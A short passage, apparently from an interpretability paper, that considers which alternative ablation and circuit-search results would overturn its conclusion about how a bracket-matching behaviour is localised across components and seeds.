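Other results would change this conclusion. If removing the eight strongest components together eliminated 95% of the behaviour without harming performance on unrelated text, the joint loss would far exceed the sum of the separate losses. Unfinished localisation would be the better explanation, even with the same variation between seeds. If the restricted search recovered 85% instead of 30%, the original circuit might be one of several. Researchers would then have to disable each circuit in the intact model to check whether the other could take over. But if condensing had stopped at 24 components, the conclusion would hardly change, because the small bracket-only networks can still do the task with five.
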